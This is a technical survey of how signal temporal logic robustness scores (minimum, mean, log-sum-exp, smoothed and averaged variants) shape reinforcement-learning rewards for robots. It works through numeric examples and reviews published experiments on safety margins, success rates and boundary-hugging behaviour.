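The guarantee concerns displacements, and small disturbances can add up to a large displacement. A sloping floor that pushes the robot 1 centimetre sideways each second will move it 20 centimetres in 20 seconds, unless its controller corrects for the drift. The guarantee can also understate how much displacement is safe. Under the rule "drive faster than 2 metres per second or slower than 3", a robot travelling at 2.5 has a robustness of 0.5, although no speed would break the rule.

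### Feedback about one moment

Suppose a designer checks the robot's clearance at four moments on each of three trips:

| Trip | Clearance in metres |
|---|---|
| A, one near miss | 0.1, 3, 3, 3 |
| B, steadily safe | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
| C, one violation | −0.2, 4, 4, 4 |

The rule is "always stay clear of the line", so the robustness is the minimum signed distance from the line over all moments. B scores 0.6, A scores 0.1 and C scores −0.2, which is the right order if crossing the line is unacceptable.

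The minimum gives a learner little feedback, though. On trip A, only a change at the first check can raise the score. On trip B, all four checks tie, so improving three of them doesn't raise the score until the fourth improves too. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this the shadowing problem. A learner that tries small variations and sees only the score may improve on most of the trip without its score rising.

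The minimum also gives the robot no reason to keep more clearance than it has at its closest point to the line. Suppose every route includes a narrow landing where the robot can get no more than 10 centimetres from the line. Its robustness can't exceed 0.1, and it stays at 0.1 if the robot keeps to 10 centimetres for the rest of the trip. If the task reward favours the shortest route, which runs beside the line, we should expect the robot to reduce its clearance to 10 centimetres everywhere else. Similarly, once a violation of 20 centimetres is unavoidable, further violations up to that depth don't lower its robustness.

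Averaging removes these problems but creates a worse one. C, the trip that crossed the line, ranks first with a mean clearance of 2.95, followed by A with 2.28 and B, the steadily safe trip, with 0.60. C would still rank above B if it had gone 9 metres over the line.

A designer can end up rewarding the average margin without choosing to. Standard reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from each step, so rewarding the robot with its current margin at every step rewards its total margin over the trip. For trips of a fixed length, the total ranks them exactly as the mean does. A minimum over the trip doesn't fit this form. Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, faced the same difficulty with "eventually" rules and changed the learning update to pass back the larger of the present margin and the best value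 still to come. Safety value functions in control theory similarly pass back the worst future margin.

### Smoothed scores

Smoothed semantics replace the minimum and maximum with functions that respond to several moments at once, which gives gradient-based training more to work with. The most common replacement is log-sum-exp. For margins m₁ to mₙ it uses

smooth minimum = −(1/β) ln Σ exp(−β mᵢ)

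smooth maximum = (1/β) ln Σ exp(β mᵢ)

The smooth minimum is between 0 and (ln n)/β below the true minimum, and the smooth maximum is between 0 and (ln n)/β above the true maximum. Both errors are largest when all the margins are equal and shrink as β grows. Li and colleagues show that in a rule with several layers of operators, the bounds for the layers add up.

Log-sum-exp isn't sound for rules that contain "eventually" or "or", because its smooth maximum overestimates the true maximum. Suppose the robot must eventually enter the mail room but is 10 centimetres short of the door at each of four checks. The true robustness is −0.1. At β = 10, the smooth maximum is −0.1 + (ln 4)/10 ≈ 0.04, so the score is positive even though the robot never entered the room.

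Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, fix this by keeping the log-sum-exp minimum and replacing the maximum with a softmax-weighted average:

smooth maximum = Σ mᵢ exp(k mᵢ) / Σ exp(k mᵢ)

A weighted average can't exceed its largest entry, so both replacements now err downwards, and a positive score guarantees that the trajectory satisfied the rule. A softmin-weighted average, the mirror image of this formula, would be unsafe as a replacement for the minimum because it errs upwards. At k = 1 it gives trip C a score of −0.02, and one more check at 4 metres would raise the score to +0.04.

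A score that errs downwards can also make a planner reject a safe route. If a robot keeps 10 centimetres of clearance at 20 successive moments, the log-sum-exp minimum with a parameter of 2 scores it at 0.1 − (ln 20)/2 ≈ −1.4, and a planner relying on that score would reject the route. Gilpin and colleagues set their parameters to 10 to get a simulated robot through a narrow tunnel between obstacles, and note that an overly conservative score would have made the planner miss the solution. With the parameters at 2, on an easier map, their robot reached its targets early and spent extra time inside them.

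#### Arithmetic and geometric means

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, set out to reward trajectories that satisfy a rule at more moments and by more. They scale all signals to lie between −1 and 1. For "and" and "always", their score is

(Π (1 + mᵢ))^(1/n) − 1 if every margin is positive

(1/n) Σ min(mᵢ, 0) otherwise

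A legal trajectory gets a geometric mean that counts every moment, while an illegal one gets the average of its violations, with its safe moments counted as zero. The score always has the right sign, but it jumps as the worst margin crosses zero. With trip A's clearances divided by 10 to bring them into range, the score is about 0.22 when the first check is just above the line and 0 when it is exactly on it. In effect, the formula contains a pass/fail bonus that is larger when the rest of the trip has larger clearances.

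#### Shadow-lifting

Varnai and Dimarogonas wanted a score that rewards partial progress without such jumps. Their condition, shadow-lifting, is that when all the margins are equal and not zero, raising any one of them raises the score. Their own metric starts from the worst margin w and measures how far each other margin is from it, relative to its size: gᵢ = (mᵢ − w)/w. The score is

Σ mᵢ exp(−ν gᵢ) / Σ exp(−ν gᵢ) if w is positive

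Σ w exp(gᵢ) exp(ν gᵢ) / Σ exp(ν gᵢ) if w is negative

and zero if w is zero. A larger ν brings it closer to the plain minimum.

With ν = 3, the value they used in simulation, two margins of 1 and 1 score 1. Raising one of them to 1.2 lifts the score to 1.07, but raising it to 3 lowers the score to 1.005. They show that any score with all the properties they require must fall back in this way. The learner gets credit for moving one margin a little ahead of the rest but loses most of it if that margin gets far ahead, so it does best by raising them all together.

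They also prove that no way of scoring "and" can be sound in both directions, smooth everywhere and idempotent (meaning that equal margins of m score m). If one of two margins is zero and the other is positive, the score must be zero, however large the positive margin is, because the score has to change sign when the first margin does. So if both margins start at zero, raising only one of them leaves the score at zero. For a smooth function, raising both by a tiny amount ε then has no first-order effect either, but idempotence requires the score to rise by ε.

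Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic*, point out that a measure with shadow-lifting cannot be both idempotent and associative. Without associativity, the way a designer groups requirements can change the score. Under arithmetic-geometric mean robustness, margins of −0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 score −0.067 if combined all at once, −0.05 if the designer first combines the violation with one of the safe margins, and −0.1 if the designer first combines the two safe margins.

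| Score | Positive score guarantees the rule was satisfied | Smooth | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum | Yes | No, kinks where margins tie | No |
| Plain mean | No | Yes | Yes |
| Log-sum-exp | Only without "or", "eventually" or "until" | Yes | Yes |
| Gilpin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | Yes | No, jumps at zero | Yes |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | Yes | Yes, except at some ties | Yes |

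*Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (Dhonthi, Schillinger and colleagues, 2021) contains a similar comparison that differs on some entries. It lists log-sum-exp and the measure of Gilpin and colleagues as lacking shadow-lifting, but both have it under the definition above, because when n margins are equal, each one's share of the gradient is 1/n. It also lists the arithmetic-geometric mean as smooth, despite its jump at zero.

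Soundness proofs for smoothed scores are easy to get wrong, and so is the code that computes the scores. *GradSTL* (2025) addresses both problems with the proof assistant Isabelle, which checked that the smooth semantics is sound and the derivative formula is correct, then generated the code from the verified definitions. Chevallier and colleagues do the same for a related logic.

### Which scores let comfortable moments pay

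The three trips show what these properties leave out:

| Score | A, near miss | B, steadily safe | C, violation | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.20 | B, A, C |
| Mean | 2.28 | 0.60 | 2.95 | C, A, B |
| Log-sum-exp, β = 1 | −0.05 | −0.79 | −0.24 | A, C, B |
| Log-sum-exp, β = 10 | 0.10 | 0.46 | −0.20 | B, A, C |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean, margins divided by 10 | 0.22 | 0.06 | −0.005 | A, B, C |
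| Varnai and Dimarogonas, ν = 3 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.20 | B, A, C |

The rule contains only "always", so log-sum-exp is sound here, and Gilpin and colleagues' measure gives the same scores. But at β = 1, trip C, which crossed the line, scores higher than the trip that never came within half a metre of it. Soundness only requires that C's score isn't positive. It doesn't prevent C from outscoring a safe trip whose score has fallen below zero, and an agent that maximises the score responds to which trip scores higher.

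Log-sum-exp fails differently from the mean. C gains nothing from its comfortable moments, since its score is slightly below its worst margin. B loses because all four of its moments are equally close to the boundary, which puts its score the full (ln 4)/β below its worst margin, or 1.39 at β = 1. B overtakes C when β passes about 1.7 and A when it passes about 2.8.

The longer the trip, the larger β has to be. A robot that checks its clearance 50 times a second for a minute records 3,000 margins, and (ln 3,000)/10 is 0.80. At that length, B scores just below −0.20 even at β = 10, and C beats it again. To guarantee that one trip outranks another whenever its worst margin is better by at least g, the designer needs β > (ln n)/g. For a difference of 10 centimetres over 3,000 checks, β must be above 80.

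Li and colleagues write that log-sum-exp smoothing leaves the optimal policy unchanged. That can't hold for every β, because an agent choosing only among these three trips would pick B under the minimum and A at β = 1. *STLCG++* (2025) describes a common compromise in deep learning, in which the approximation starts loose and becomes more accurate towards the end of training. The ranking is then correct by the end, but a policy that has settled into one kind of route may not switch.

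Under the arithmetic-geometric mean, large clearances at other moments can offset a near miss but never a violation. Trip A scores far higher than B, and C scores below both, as any trip with a violation must. The metric of Varnai and Dimarogonas ignores the 3-metre clearances on trip A because they are 30 times the worst one, but it does count clearances closer in size to the worst. A trip with one check at 0.1 and 999 at 0.2 scores 0.198, more than a trip that holds 0.15 throughout, so a long enough stretch of slightly better clearance can offset a near miss under this metric too.

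### Long trips and unplanned buffers

*SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these differences matter when an optimiser treats robustness as a constraint. A simulated wheeled robot had to stay out of a forbidden disc until it reached a target, using as little control effort as possible. The optimiser started from a path on which the robot cut 1.5 centimetres into the disc and then waited beside it. Plain log-sum-exp gave this illegal path a score of +0.024. When required to keep the score at or above zero, the optimiser returned a path that went 5.8 centimetres into the disc.

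They also tested generalised-mean robustness, a later relative of the arithmetic-geometric mean. It always has the right sign, and the optimiser returned paths that came within a millimetre of violating the rule. The one-dimensional example predicts this kind of boundary-hugging for a limit.

Log-sum-exp, made sound by subtracting its largest possible error, left the robot 4.5 centimetres clear, and sparsemax, the newly proposed score, left 8.7. Nobody specified these buffers; they arise because both scores underestimate the true margin, so a path must be some distance inside the legal region before its score reaches zero.

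The researchers then required a score of at least 0.2 metres. The two scores that underestimate the margin produced true margins of 0.22 and 0.25 metres. One version of the generalised mean produced a true margin below a millimetre, because stretches of the path with wide margins had raised its score to 0.2. (Its designers instead maximise the score and set the margin with a separate constraint.) A designer who sets a minimum for an averaged score therefore can't assume that the whole path keeps that clearance.

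Another problem is that even a correct score can have a gradient that gives the optimiser little help in locating the violation. In a second simulation, a robot arm entered a zone reserved for a person's hand for about a third of a second, then waited safely just outside. Under log-sum-exp, the moments of violation carried 22% of the gradient's weight when the task lasted 10 seconds, but only 4% when it lasted 80. The rest of the weight fell on moments when the arm was safe.

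Sparsemax is meant to avoid this. Its smooth minimum is

minₚ [Σ pᵢ mᵢ + (γ/2) Σ pᵢ²] − γ/2

where the weights pᵢ are at least zero and add up to 1. The squared term spreads weight across margins that are close to the worst one, and every margin beyond a certain distance gets a weight of exactly zero. In the arm simulation, all the weight stayed on the violation at every length of task. The error is at most γ/2 however many moments there are, so with γ = 1, trip B would score above 0.1 even with 3,000 checks, and C would still score −0.2. But a moment with zero weight has no influence at all, so, as Damera and colleagues point out, the optimiser gets no warning of one that is about to become critical. That is a milder form of the minimum's own weakness.

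### Expected margin and the probability of satisfaction

All these scores apply to a single trajectory. When the world or the policy is random, each policy produces many trajectories, and the designer has to combine their scores too. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016) sets out two objectives side by side:

maximise Pr[the trajectory satisfies the rule]

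maximise E[ρ]

The second averages over trajectories even if the score for each one is a strict minimum. Good trips can therefore pay for bad ones, just as good moments pay for bad ones under the mean. (Safe answers can offset unsafe ones in the same way when a language model trains on its average safety score across prompts.)

Jones and colleagues give conditions under which a policy that maximises expected robustness should also maximise the probability of satisfaction. Their result covers rules of the form "eventually ψ" in a world divided into regions, where each state records the last few regions the system has visited. Every state must either always satisfy ψ or never do so. Robustness must have an upper and a lower bound. States nearer to the satisfying set, or deeper inside it, must be at least as likely as others to exceed any given level of robustness.

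To see what the proof relies on, write p for the probability of satisfaction, G for the average margin of the trajectories that succeed and F for the average shortfall of those that fail. Then

E[ρ] = pG − (1 − p)F

With G and F fixed, raising p always raises the expected robustness. The proof makes a similar split and also holds the other terms fixed while p changes. But a policy that changes p will often change G as well, so the result also requires that when policies succeed more often, any drop in their average margin of success doesn't outweigh the gain.

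A choice between two goal rooms breaks that condition while meeting the other three. The robot can always reach a small room, where its margin is 0.1. It can reach the middle of a large room, where its margin is 2, nine times out of ten, but otherwise gets stuck outside with a margin of −0.2. The small room gives a success probability of 1 and an expected robustness of 0.1. The large room gives 0.9 and

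0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−0.2) = 1.78

A robot that maximises expected robustness heads for the large room and fails one time in ten.

The same numbers can describe a safety rule, a case the proposition doesn't cover. Suppose one route runs beside the yellow line and always keeps the robot 10 centimetres from it. Another crosses a busy lobby, usually 2 metres from the line, but on one trip in ten people push the robot 20 centimetres over it. A robot that maximises expected margin takes the lobby route because the average clearance is far greater, even though it breaks the rule far more often there. A robot that stays close to the boundary can therefore be safer than one that usually keeps far from it.

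The two objectives agree when, for every level of margin, one policy is more likely than another to exceed it, because that policy then scores better on both. This holds for the noisy agent in the one-dimensional example. Its error was the same wherever it aimed, so aiming further from the hazard both raised its average margin and lowered its chance of a violation. Jones and colleagues saw a similar link in a simulated task where a robot that stayed deep inside a region was less likely to drift out of it.

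Expected robustness has an advantage over success probability when success is rare or impossible. If no policy can satisfy the rule, every policy has a success probability of zero, but expected robustness still favours the one that comes closest. This partial credit can also help a learner that hasn't yet succeeded. *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models* (2013) uses both robustness and satisfaction probability to choose a system's settings.

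A designer can also cap the clearance that counts toward the score. With a cap of 10 centimetres, the route beside the line still averages 0.1 and the lobby falls to 0.07. With a cap above about 13 centimetres, the lobby scores higher again. Another option is to leave the margin uncapped and add the pass/fail penalty of 20 from the earlier example, which lowers the lobby's expected score from 1.78 to −0.22.

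*Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combines the two objectives by maximising the probability that robustness reaches a chosen level δ. It measures robustness in time, as how far events could shift before they broke the rule, but the formula also works for distances. With δ at 10 centimetres, the route beside the line succeeds every time and the route through the lobby nine times in ten. With δ at 50 centimetres, the route beside the line never succeeds, so the robot chooses the lobby again.

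## Experiments with rewards written in temporal logic

A delivery robot that maximises its expected margin may take a different route from one that maximises its chance of obeying the rule. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) set out both objectives and tested how much the choice between them matters. The experiments used Q-learning to train an agent for each objective on two small grid worlds. Q-learning keeps a table that estimates the future reward of every action in every state, and corrects it after each move.

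### One learner, two objectives

In the first task, the agent started near one corner of a six-by-six grid of unit squares. It had seven moves to reach a two-by-two goal region in the opposite corner, and its moves went as intended 93% of the time. In the second task, the agent had to keep returning to two squares, A and B, on a four-by-four grid. The researchers trained each policy for the first task for 1,700 episodes and tested it on 1,000 runs. For the second task, they trained each policy for 2,000 episodes and tested it on 500 runs.

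| Task | Trained to maximise | Mean robustness | Share of runs that satisfied the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the region | Probability of satisfaction | 0.523 | 0.999 |
| Reach the region | Expected robustness | 1.497 | 1.000 |
| Keep visiting A and B | Probability of satisfaction | 0.084 | 0.732 |
| Keep visiting A and B | Expected robustness | 0.422 | 0.936 |

On the first task both policies almost always succeeded, but they stopped in different places. Three of the four goal squares lie along the region's edge, with centres 0.5 inside it. The fourth, in the corner of the grid, has its centre 1.5 inside. Because the rule says "eventually", a run's robustness is the greatest depth it reached. The averages therefore imply that the first policy reached the corner square on about 24 of its 1,000 runs, and the second on about 997.

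The pass/fail agent thus settled just inside a boundary when it could have gone deeper, but for a different reason from the one-dimensional agent, whose task reward pulled it towards the hazard. The pass/fail agent came from outside and got no reward for going further once it was in, which took one extra move out of seven. The boundary was the edge of a goal, with no hazard beyond it, so the experiment didn't measure how closely either policy would pass a danger.

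The second task separates the effect of the objective from the effect of learning. A and B are single squares, so every successful run scores exactly 0.5 and neither policy can gain by going deeper. The gap in mean robustness therefore comes from how often and how badly the policies failed. Judging by the averages, failed runs fell short by about 1.05 under the pass/fail objective and 0.72 under the margin objective.

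One policy succeeded 93.6% of the time, so a learner that maximised the probability of success would have done at least as well. The pass/fail learner succeeded 73.2% of the time, so its training ended before it found the best policy. Aksaray and colleagues explain that robustness gives partial credit to a run that nearly keeps the schedule, while the pass/fail learner searches more or less at random until it finds a success.

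Their training settings made it hard to recover from a slow start. The learning rate, which sets how much each new experience changes the table, was 0.95ᵏ in episode k and fell below 1% after 90 episodes. The convergence theorem they cite requires the learning rates to sum to infinity, but these sum to 19.

### What the step-by-step rewards maximise

Q-learning needs a reward after every step, whereas robustness belongs to a whole run. To bridge the gap, Aksaray and colleagues started from the log-sum-exp approximation and dropped the logarithm. What remains is a sum, so the agent can collect it one step at a time:

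reward for an "eventually" rule = exp(βm)

reward for an "always" rule = −exp(−βm)

Here m is the margin at that step, or over the last few steps if the rule needs them, and β was 50. In their proof, they argue that dropping the logarithm leaves the best policy unchanged because a logarithm always rises with its argument. This holds for a single trajectory but can fail for an average over random trajectories, because the average of a logarithm can rank policies differently from the logarithm of an average.

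Suppose one policy always reaches a margin of 1.0, while another reaches 1.5 on one run in a hundred and misses the region by 0.5 on the rest. Their expected robustness is 1.0 and −0.48, respectively. With β = 50, and counting only the best step of each run, the second policy's expected reward is about 700 million times as large as the first's, because exp(75)/100 is far larger than exp(50). The paper's theorem bounds the loss in expected robustness from the approximation at (ln 8)/50, or about 0.04, for a task as long as the first one, but the loss in this example is 1.48.

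The distortion is reversed for "always" rules. If each of the delivery robot's trips is treated as a single check, the route beside the yellow line, with its steady margin of 0.1, earns −0.007. The lobby route usually has a margin of 2 but goes 0.2 over the line on one trip in ten, so it earns about −2,200 on average. Expected robustness favoured the lobby, but the reward that is supposed to stand in for it strongly favours the route beside the line. In effect, exponential rewards make the learner gamble to get deeper into a goal, but avoid even rare violations of a safety rule.

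The first grid result still holds despite this problem because the agent could reach the corner square on almost every run, so it had little opportunity to gamble. In the second task, the pass/fail reward gave a penalty of about 1 for each stretch of time in which the agent missed a visit. It therefore counted missed stretches rather than failed runs, which may explain some of the gap in success rates.

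### Requiring a margin instead of maximising it

In *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues tested a policy that maximises its chance of reaching a required time margin. Their simulated warehouse robot had to reach a storage area and stay there for two steps. The policy maximised the probability that the run would still obey this rule if everything happened up to two steps late. A second policy maximised the expected distance margin under the worst such delay.

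After 10,000 episodes, the two policies obeyed the original rule on 96.7% and 95.7% of 1,000 test runs. The mean distance margin was 0.994 for the policy with the required time margin and 1.274 for the one that maximised distance. Wang and colleagues call the differences between the objectives statistically insignificant. That is right for the success rates, where a gap of one percentage point could easily be chance. They don't report the spread of the distance margins, but in their sample path the policy that maximised distance heads for the centre of the goal, as in the 2016 experiment.

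The required time margin was two steps, but the first policy averaged 8.8. The robot took the shortest path to the storage area and stayed until the end. An agent settles at a limit when another reward favors being there, and this robot got no reward for arriving late. It got more for arriving early, because Wang and colleagues used the same exponential sum, which adds reward on every step that meets the requirement.

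They also trained both policies on a patrol task much like the 2016 one, this time with a required delay margin of one step. The success rates were 64.8% and 65.7%, so the large gap in the earlier experiment had disappeared. The learning rate stayed above 1% for about 4,500 episodes. The tasks aren't identical, but the result fits the view that the earlier pass/fail learner mainly had too little time to learn. Wang and colleagues' training curves also suggest that distance margins sped up learning on the patrol task.

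### Do smoothed scores teach better than the minimum?

Li and colleagues trained a simulated car to reach one goal, or three goals in order, without hitting a round obstacle. Their algorithm used the gradient of a smooth log-sum-exp robustness score, while an established policy-search method received the plain min-based robustness at the end of each run. The two algorithms did about equally well with one goal, but with three, the one using the smooth score learned faster and ended with higher average robustness. Raising β helped until the smooth score became too close to the minimum for its gradient to be useful. The algorithms differ in more than the score, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing.

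The printed formula for the smoothed one-goal reward also mistakenly merges the maximum over time, which "eventually" requires, into the surrounding minimum. It would score a car as if the car had to be inside the goal at every moment, so the car's distance from the goal at the start could outweigh a shallow collision. If the code matched the formula, the smoothed learner was trained on a different rule from the intended one.

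Li and colleagues let the car drive into the obstacle during training and penalized it more the deeper it went. They found that this helped learning more than giving a single penalty at contact and restarting, though they give no figures. They report only the average robustness of 40 runs at each stage of training. A run's robustness is the smaller of the car's depth in the goal and its clearance from the obstacle, so the average is a lower bound on the average closest approach to the obstacle but doesn't measure it directly.

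Varnai and Dimarogonas kept the learning algorithm the same and changed only the score. Their point robot had to visit two small circles at least once every 4 seconds, with a robustness of at least 0.05 and as little control effort as possible. One seemingly good solution was infeasible because it required the robot to cover 1.11 units in a second, slightly beyond its top speed. In some runs, a controller guided the search by trying to keep each margin above a minimum that changed over time. The table gives the share of 25 runs that found a feasible solution.

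| Score | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Their own score produced satisfactory paths 20–25% sooner than the minimum, but without guidance it led to the infeasible solution more often. They suspect that the arithmetic-geometric mean did badly because it gives too much reward for large margins in one part of the task, and because the learning algorithm handled the mean's jump at zero poorly. Without guidance, the plain minimum was the most reliable score, even though it gives feedback about only one moment.

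This experiment minimised effort subject to a required minimum margin. Going deeper into a circle means travelling further, so the lowest-effort feasible path goes only as deep as required. Successful runs under the new score converged to nearly the lowest possible effort, which implies that they ended close to the required margin. However, Varnai and Dimarogonas plot robustness on each score's own scale, so their results don't allow a direct comparison of final distances.

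Which score works best also depends on the optimiser. Dhonthi and colleagues used two general-purpose optimisers, rather than reinforcement learning, to tune nine settings of a simulated robot arm that had to visit three regions in set time windows. With Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the score from the results so far, 29.9% of attempts satisfied the rule under Gilpin and colleagues' smooth score, compared with 12.7% under the minimum and 10% under log-sum-exp. With an evolutionary method, Varnai and Dimarogonas's score did best, but only 6.7% of attempts succeeded, or about four in 60. Dhonthi and colleagues compared the scores by success rate and by how soon the first success came. Their task, like Varnai and Dimarogonas's, contained no hazard to avoid.

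### Faster robots with slightly less margin

Walking robots face a sharper conflict, because moving faster makes them more likely to fall. Singh and Saha (2022), in *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained six simulated robots with five different scores. The rule required their one-legged hopper to exceed 0.5 metres per second within any 15 steps, keep its body above 0.7 metres and lean by less than 1 radian.

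When the score is the smallest margin, the safety margins limit the reward for speed. The lean margin can never exceed 1, so a speed above 1.5 metres per second can't raise the hopper's score. Singh and Saha proposed a score that keeps rewarding speed. It averages all the margins and subtracts a penalty that grows with the gap between the largest and the smallest. This score isn't sound, because with their settings margins of 1 and −0.2 score about +0.17, even though the negative margin is a violation. They argue that soundness doesn't matter for a training reward, because the reward only has to rank behaviours and zero doesn't have to separate satisfaction from violation.

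They tested each policy on 100 runs. The average margin in the table is the min-based robustness averaged over time, and a run counts as safe if it never broke the safety part of the rule.

| Robot | Distance, minimum | Distance, new score | Average margin, minimum | Average margin, new score | Safe runs, minimum | Safe runs, new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 12.1 | 17.3 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 99 | 100 |
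| Ant | 35.0 | 85.0 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 99 | 100 |
| Walker | 8.6 | 18.7 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 99 | 100 |
| Swimmer | −1.6 | 7.2 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 100 | 99 |
| Humanoid | 6.7 | 26.8 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 99 | 100 |

The new score let the ant and the walker travel more than twice as far, and the humanoid four times as far, with slightly lower average margins and no increase in violations. Singh and Saha mention the lower margins for the ant and the humanoid, and explain them as a tradeoff for speed. They overlook the walker, whose margin fell the most. They consider the tradeoff reasonable because a safety requirement only has to be met, by any margin.

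It is less clear whether the robots came closer to falling, because Singh and Saha don't report each run's smallest margin. An average margin can conceal violations. When trained with the arithmetic-geometric mean, the hopper broke the safety rule on all 100 runs, even though its average margin was 0.58, not far below the 0.68 it achieved under the minimum.

Soundness didn't prevent this. The arithmetic-geometric mean gives any single trajectory a score with the right sign, but the learner maximised the sum of many scores, each covering a short stretch of the run, so good stretches could offset bad ones. The policies trained on the minimum had the same problem, because they maximised the sum of many short-term minimums rather than the minimum over the whole run.

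A robot can also have a high safety rate while barely moving. Under log-sum-exp, the ant was safe on every run but covered only 0.32 metres. Singh and Saha tried log-sum-exp only at β = 1, where it can rank trajectories very differently from the minimum, so we can infer little from this result about how it would do with a larger β.

### Replacing raw robustness

Recent methods for long tasks use robustness as only part of the reward, or drop it from training. One reason is that a single score at the end of a run doesn't show which actions helped. Another is that the score depends on the run's history, while standard reinforcement learning assumes the present state contains everything relevant.

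*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) breaks a rule into subgoals and chooses a time for each, such as reaching region A at step 35 and region B at step 120. The agent's state includes the time and its progress so far. At each step, the agent earns half its signed distance margin for the current subgoal. It also earns 20 points for completing a subgoal and another 20 for finishing them all without a violation. In most of the simulated environments, it loses 3 points a step once it has broken an avoidance rule. The reward includes the true robustness only at the final step.

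Meng and colleagues removed parts of this reward to see which ones mattered. They used ten tasks in which a point moves on a plane and repeated the training with seven random seeds.

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Robustness only | 11.7% |
| Robustness and violation penalty | 46.9% |
| Robustness, violation penalty and progress bonus | 49.8% |
| Robustness, violation penalty and distance to subgoal | 84.6% |
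| All terms | 89.0% |

Adding a pass/fail penalty for violations raised the success rate by 35 percentage points, and adding distance to the current subgoal raised it by another 38. In the main comparison, the full method succeeded on 86% of attempts with a simulated quadrotor, while most rival methods succeeded on less than 10%. The approach from the 2016 paper, which gives the learner a record of recent states, nearly matched the full method on the point-mass tasks but did far worse on the more complicated robots.

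Meng and colleagues thus use a margin for goals and a pass/fail penalty for hazards. The agent is rewarded at every step for going deeper into a goal region, but during the run its reward is the same whether it clears an obstacle by a centimetre or a metre. If the shortest path between two subgoals runs beside an obstacle, the theory predicts that the agent will pass close to it, leaving only as much buffer as noise makes worthwhile. Meng and colleagues report only success rates, which can't confirm or refute this prediction.

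The penalty also depends on when the violation happens. The agent loses 3 points at each step from the violation until the end of the run, so before discounting, a violation at step 10 of 100 reduces the reward by about 270 points and one at step 95 by about 15. The agent loses the final bonus in either case, but otherwise has much less reason to avoid a late violation than an early one.

#### Reward machines

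In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) maximise the probability of satisfying the rule rather than expected robustness, for the reason the lobby example illustrates. They use a reward machine, a small program that runs alongside the environment, tracks how much of the rule the agent has fulfilled and rewards it accordingly. The agent's state includes the machine's memory, so the agent doesn't need a record of everything it has done.

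Margins enter through imaginary noise. The machine treats each measurement as slightly uncertain and gives credit equal to the probability that the condition really holds. In their worked example, that probability is

h(m) = 0.5 + m, limited to between 0 and 1

An agent exactly on the boundary gets half credit, and one at least 0.5 units inside it gets full credit. This saturating margin encourages a buffer of half a unit.

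Unlike the minimum, this reward also depends on how long the agent stays near the boundary. Under a rule to always stay clear of a hazard, the machine multiplies the remaining credit by h(m) at each step. One check at a margin of 0.1 leaves 60% of the credit, while ten checks at 0.4 leave about 35% (0.9¹⁰). The minimum would rank the second run higher. Checking more often makes the difference larger because the machine treats the noise at each check as independent. Doubling the number of checks therefore makes the agent more cautious without changing the rule.

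Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy earning the maximum return of 1 satisfies the rule with probability 1. They also allow bell-shaped noise, under which h(m) approaches 1 but never reaches it. No policy can then earn a return of 1 under a rule to stay clear of a hazard, so the guarantee doesn't apply to such rules.

In their experiments, a signal x had to rise above 3 and later fall below −3 while always staying between −6 and 6. An agent controlling x would therefore have to turn back somewhere between 3 and 6. A pass/fail score would accept any turning point in that range. Min-based robustness would be highest at 4.5, midway between the edge of the target and the edge of the unsafe region. With the half-unit cap from the worked example, every turning point from 3.5 to 5.5 would earn full credit, and any other reward in the task would determine where in that range the agent turned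 back.

Bozkurt and colleagues report that reward machines led to higher satisfaction rates and higher robustness than robustness-based rewards, even though they used robustness only to evaluate the reward-machine policies, not to train them. The robustness they measured covers the whole rule, including the targets, so it gives only a lower bound on the agent's distance from the unsafe region. The agent may have stayed considerably further away.

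## Experiments with safety budgets in simulated tasks

Most simulated safety experiments use a cruder score than robustness. They add a fixed amount for each unsafe step and limit the total. The trained agent may stay below that limit, reach it or exceed it.

### A cliff with a pass/fail penalty

The best-known experiment with a pass/fail penalty has no budget. It is a grid world in the *Q-learning* section of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. The grid is four squares high and twelve wide, and the agent must get from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each move and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. During training, it takes the action it rates highest 90% of the time and picks at random otherwise.

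The example compares Q-learning with a similar algorithm, SARSA. They differ in the target towards which they correct the value of the action just taken:

Q-learning: reward + value of the best action in the next square

SARSA: reward + value of the action the agent actually takes next

SARSA's target includes the effects of the agent's random moves, while Q-learning's leaves them out. Q-learning learned the shortest path, along the edge of the cliff, while SARSA learned a longer path through the upper part of the grid. The Q-learning agent received less reward during training because its random moves sometimes took it over the edge.

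The edge path takes 13 moves and a path along the top row takes 17, so the detour lowers the score by 4 points. On the edge path, the agent passes ten squares directly above the cliff, with a 2.5% chance of a random step down from each. It therefore has about a 22% chance of falling on each crossing, which lowers the score by more than 22 points on average.

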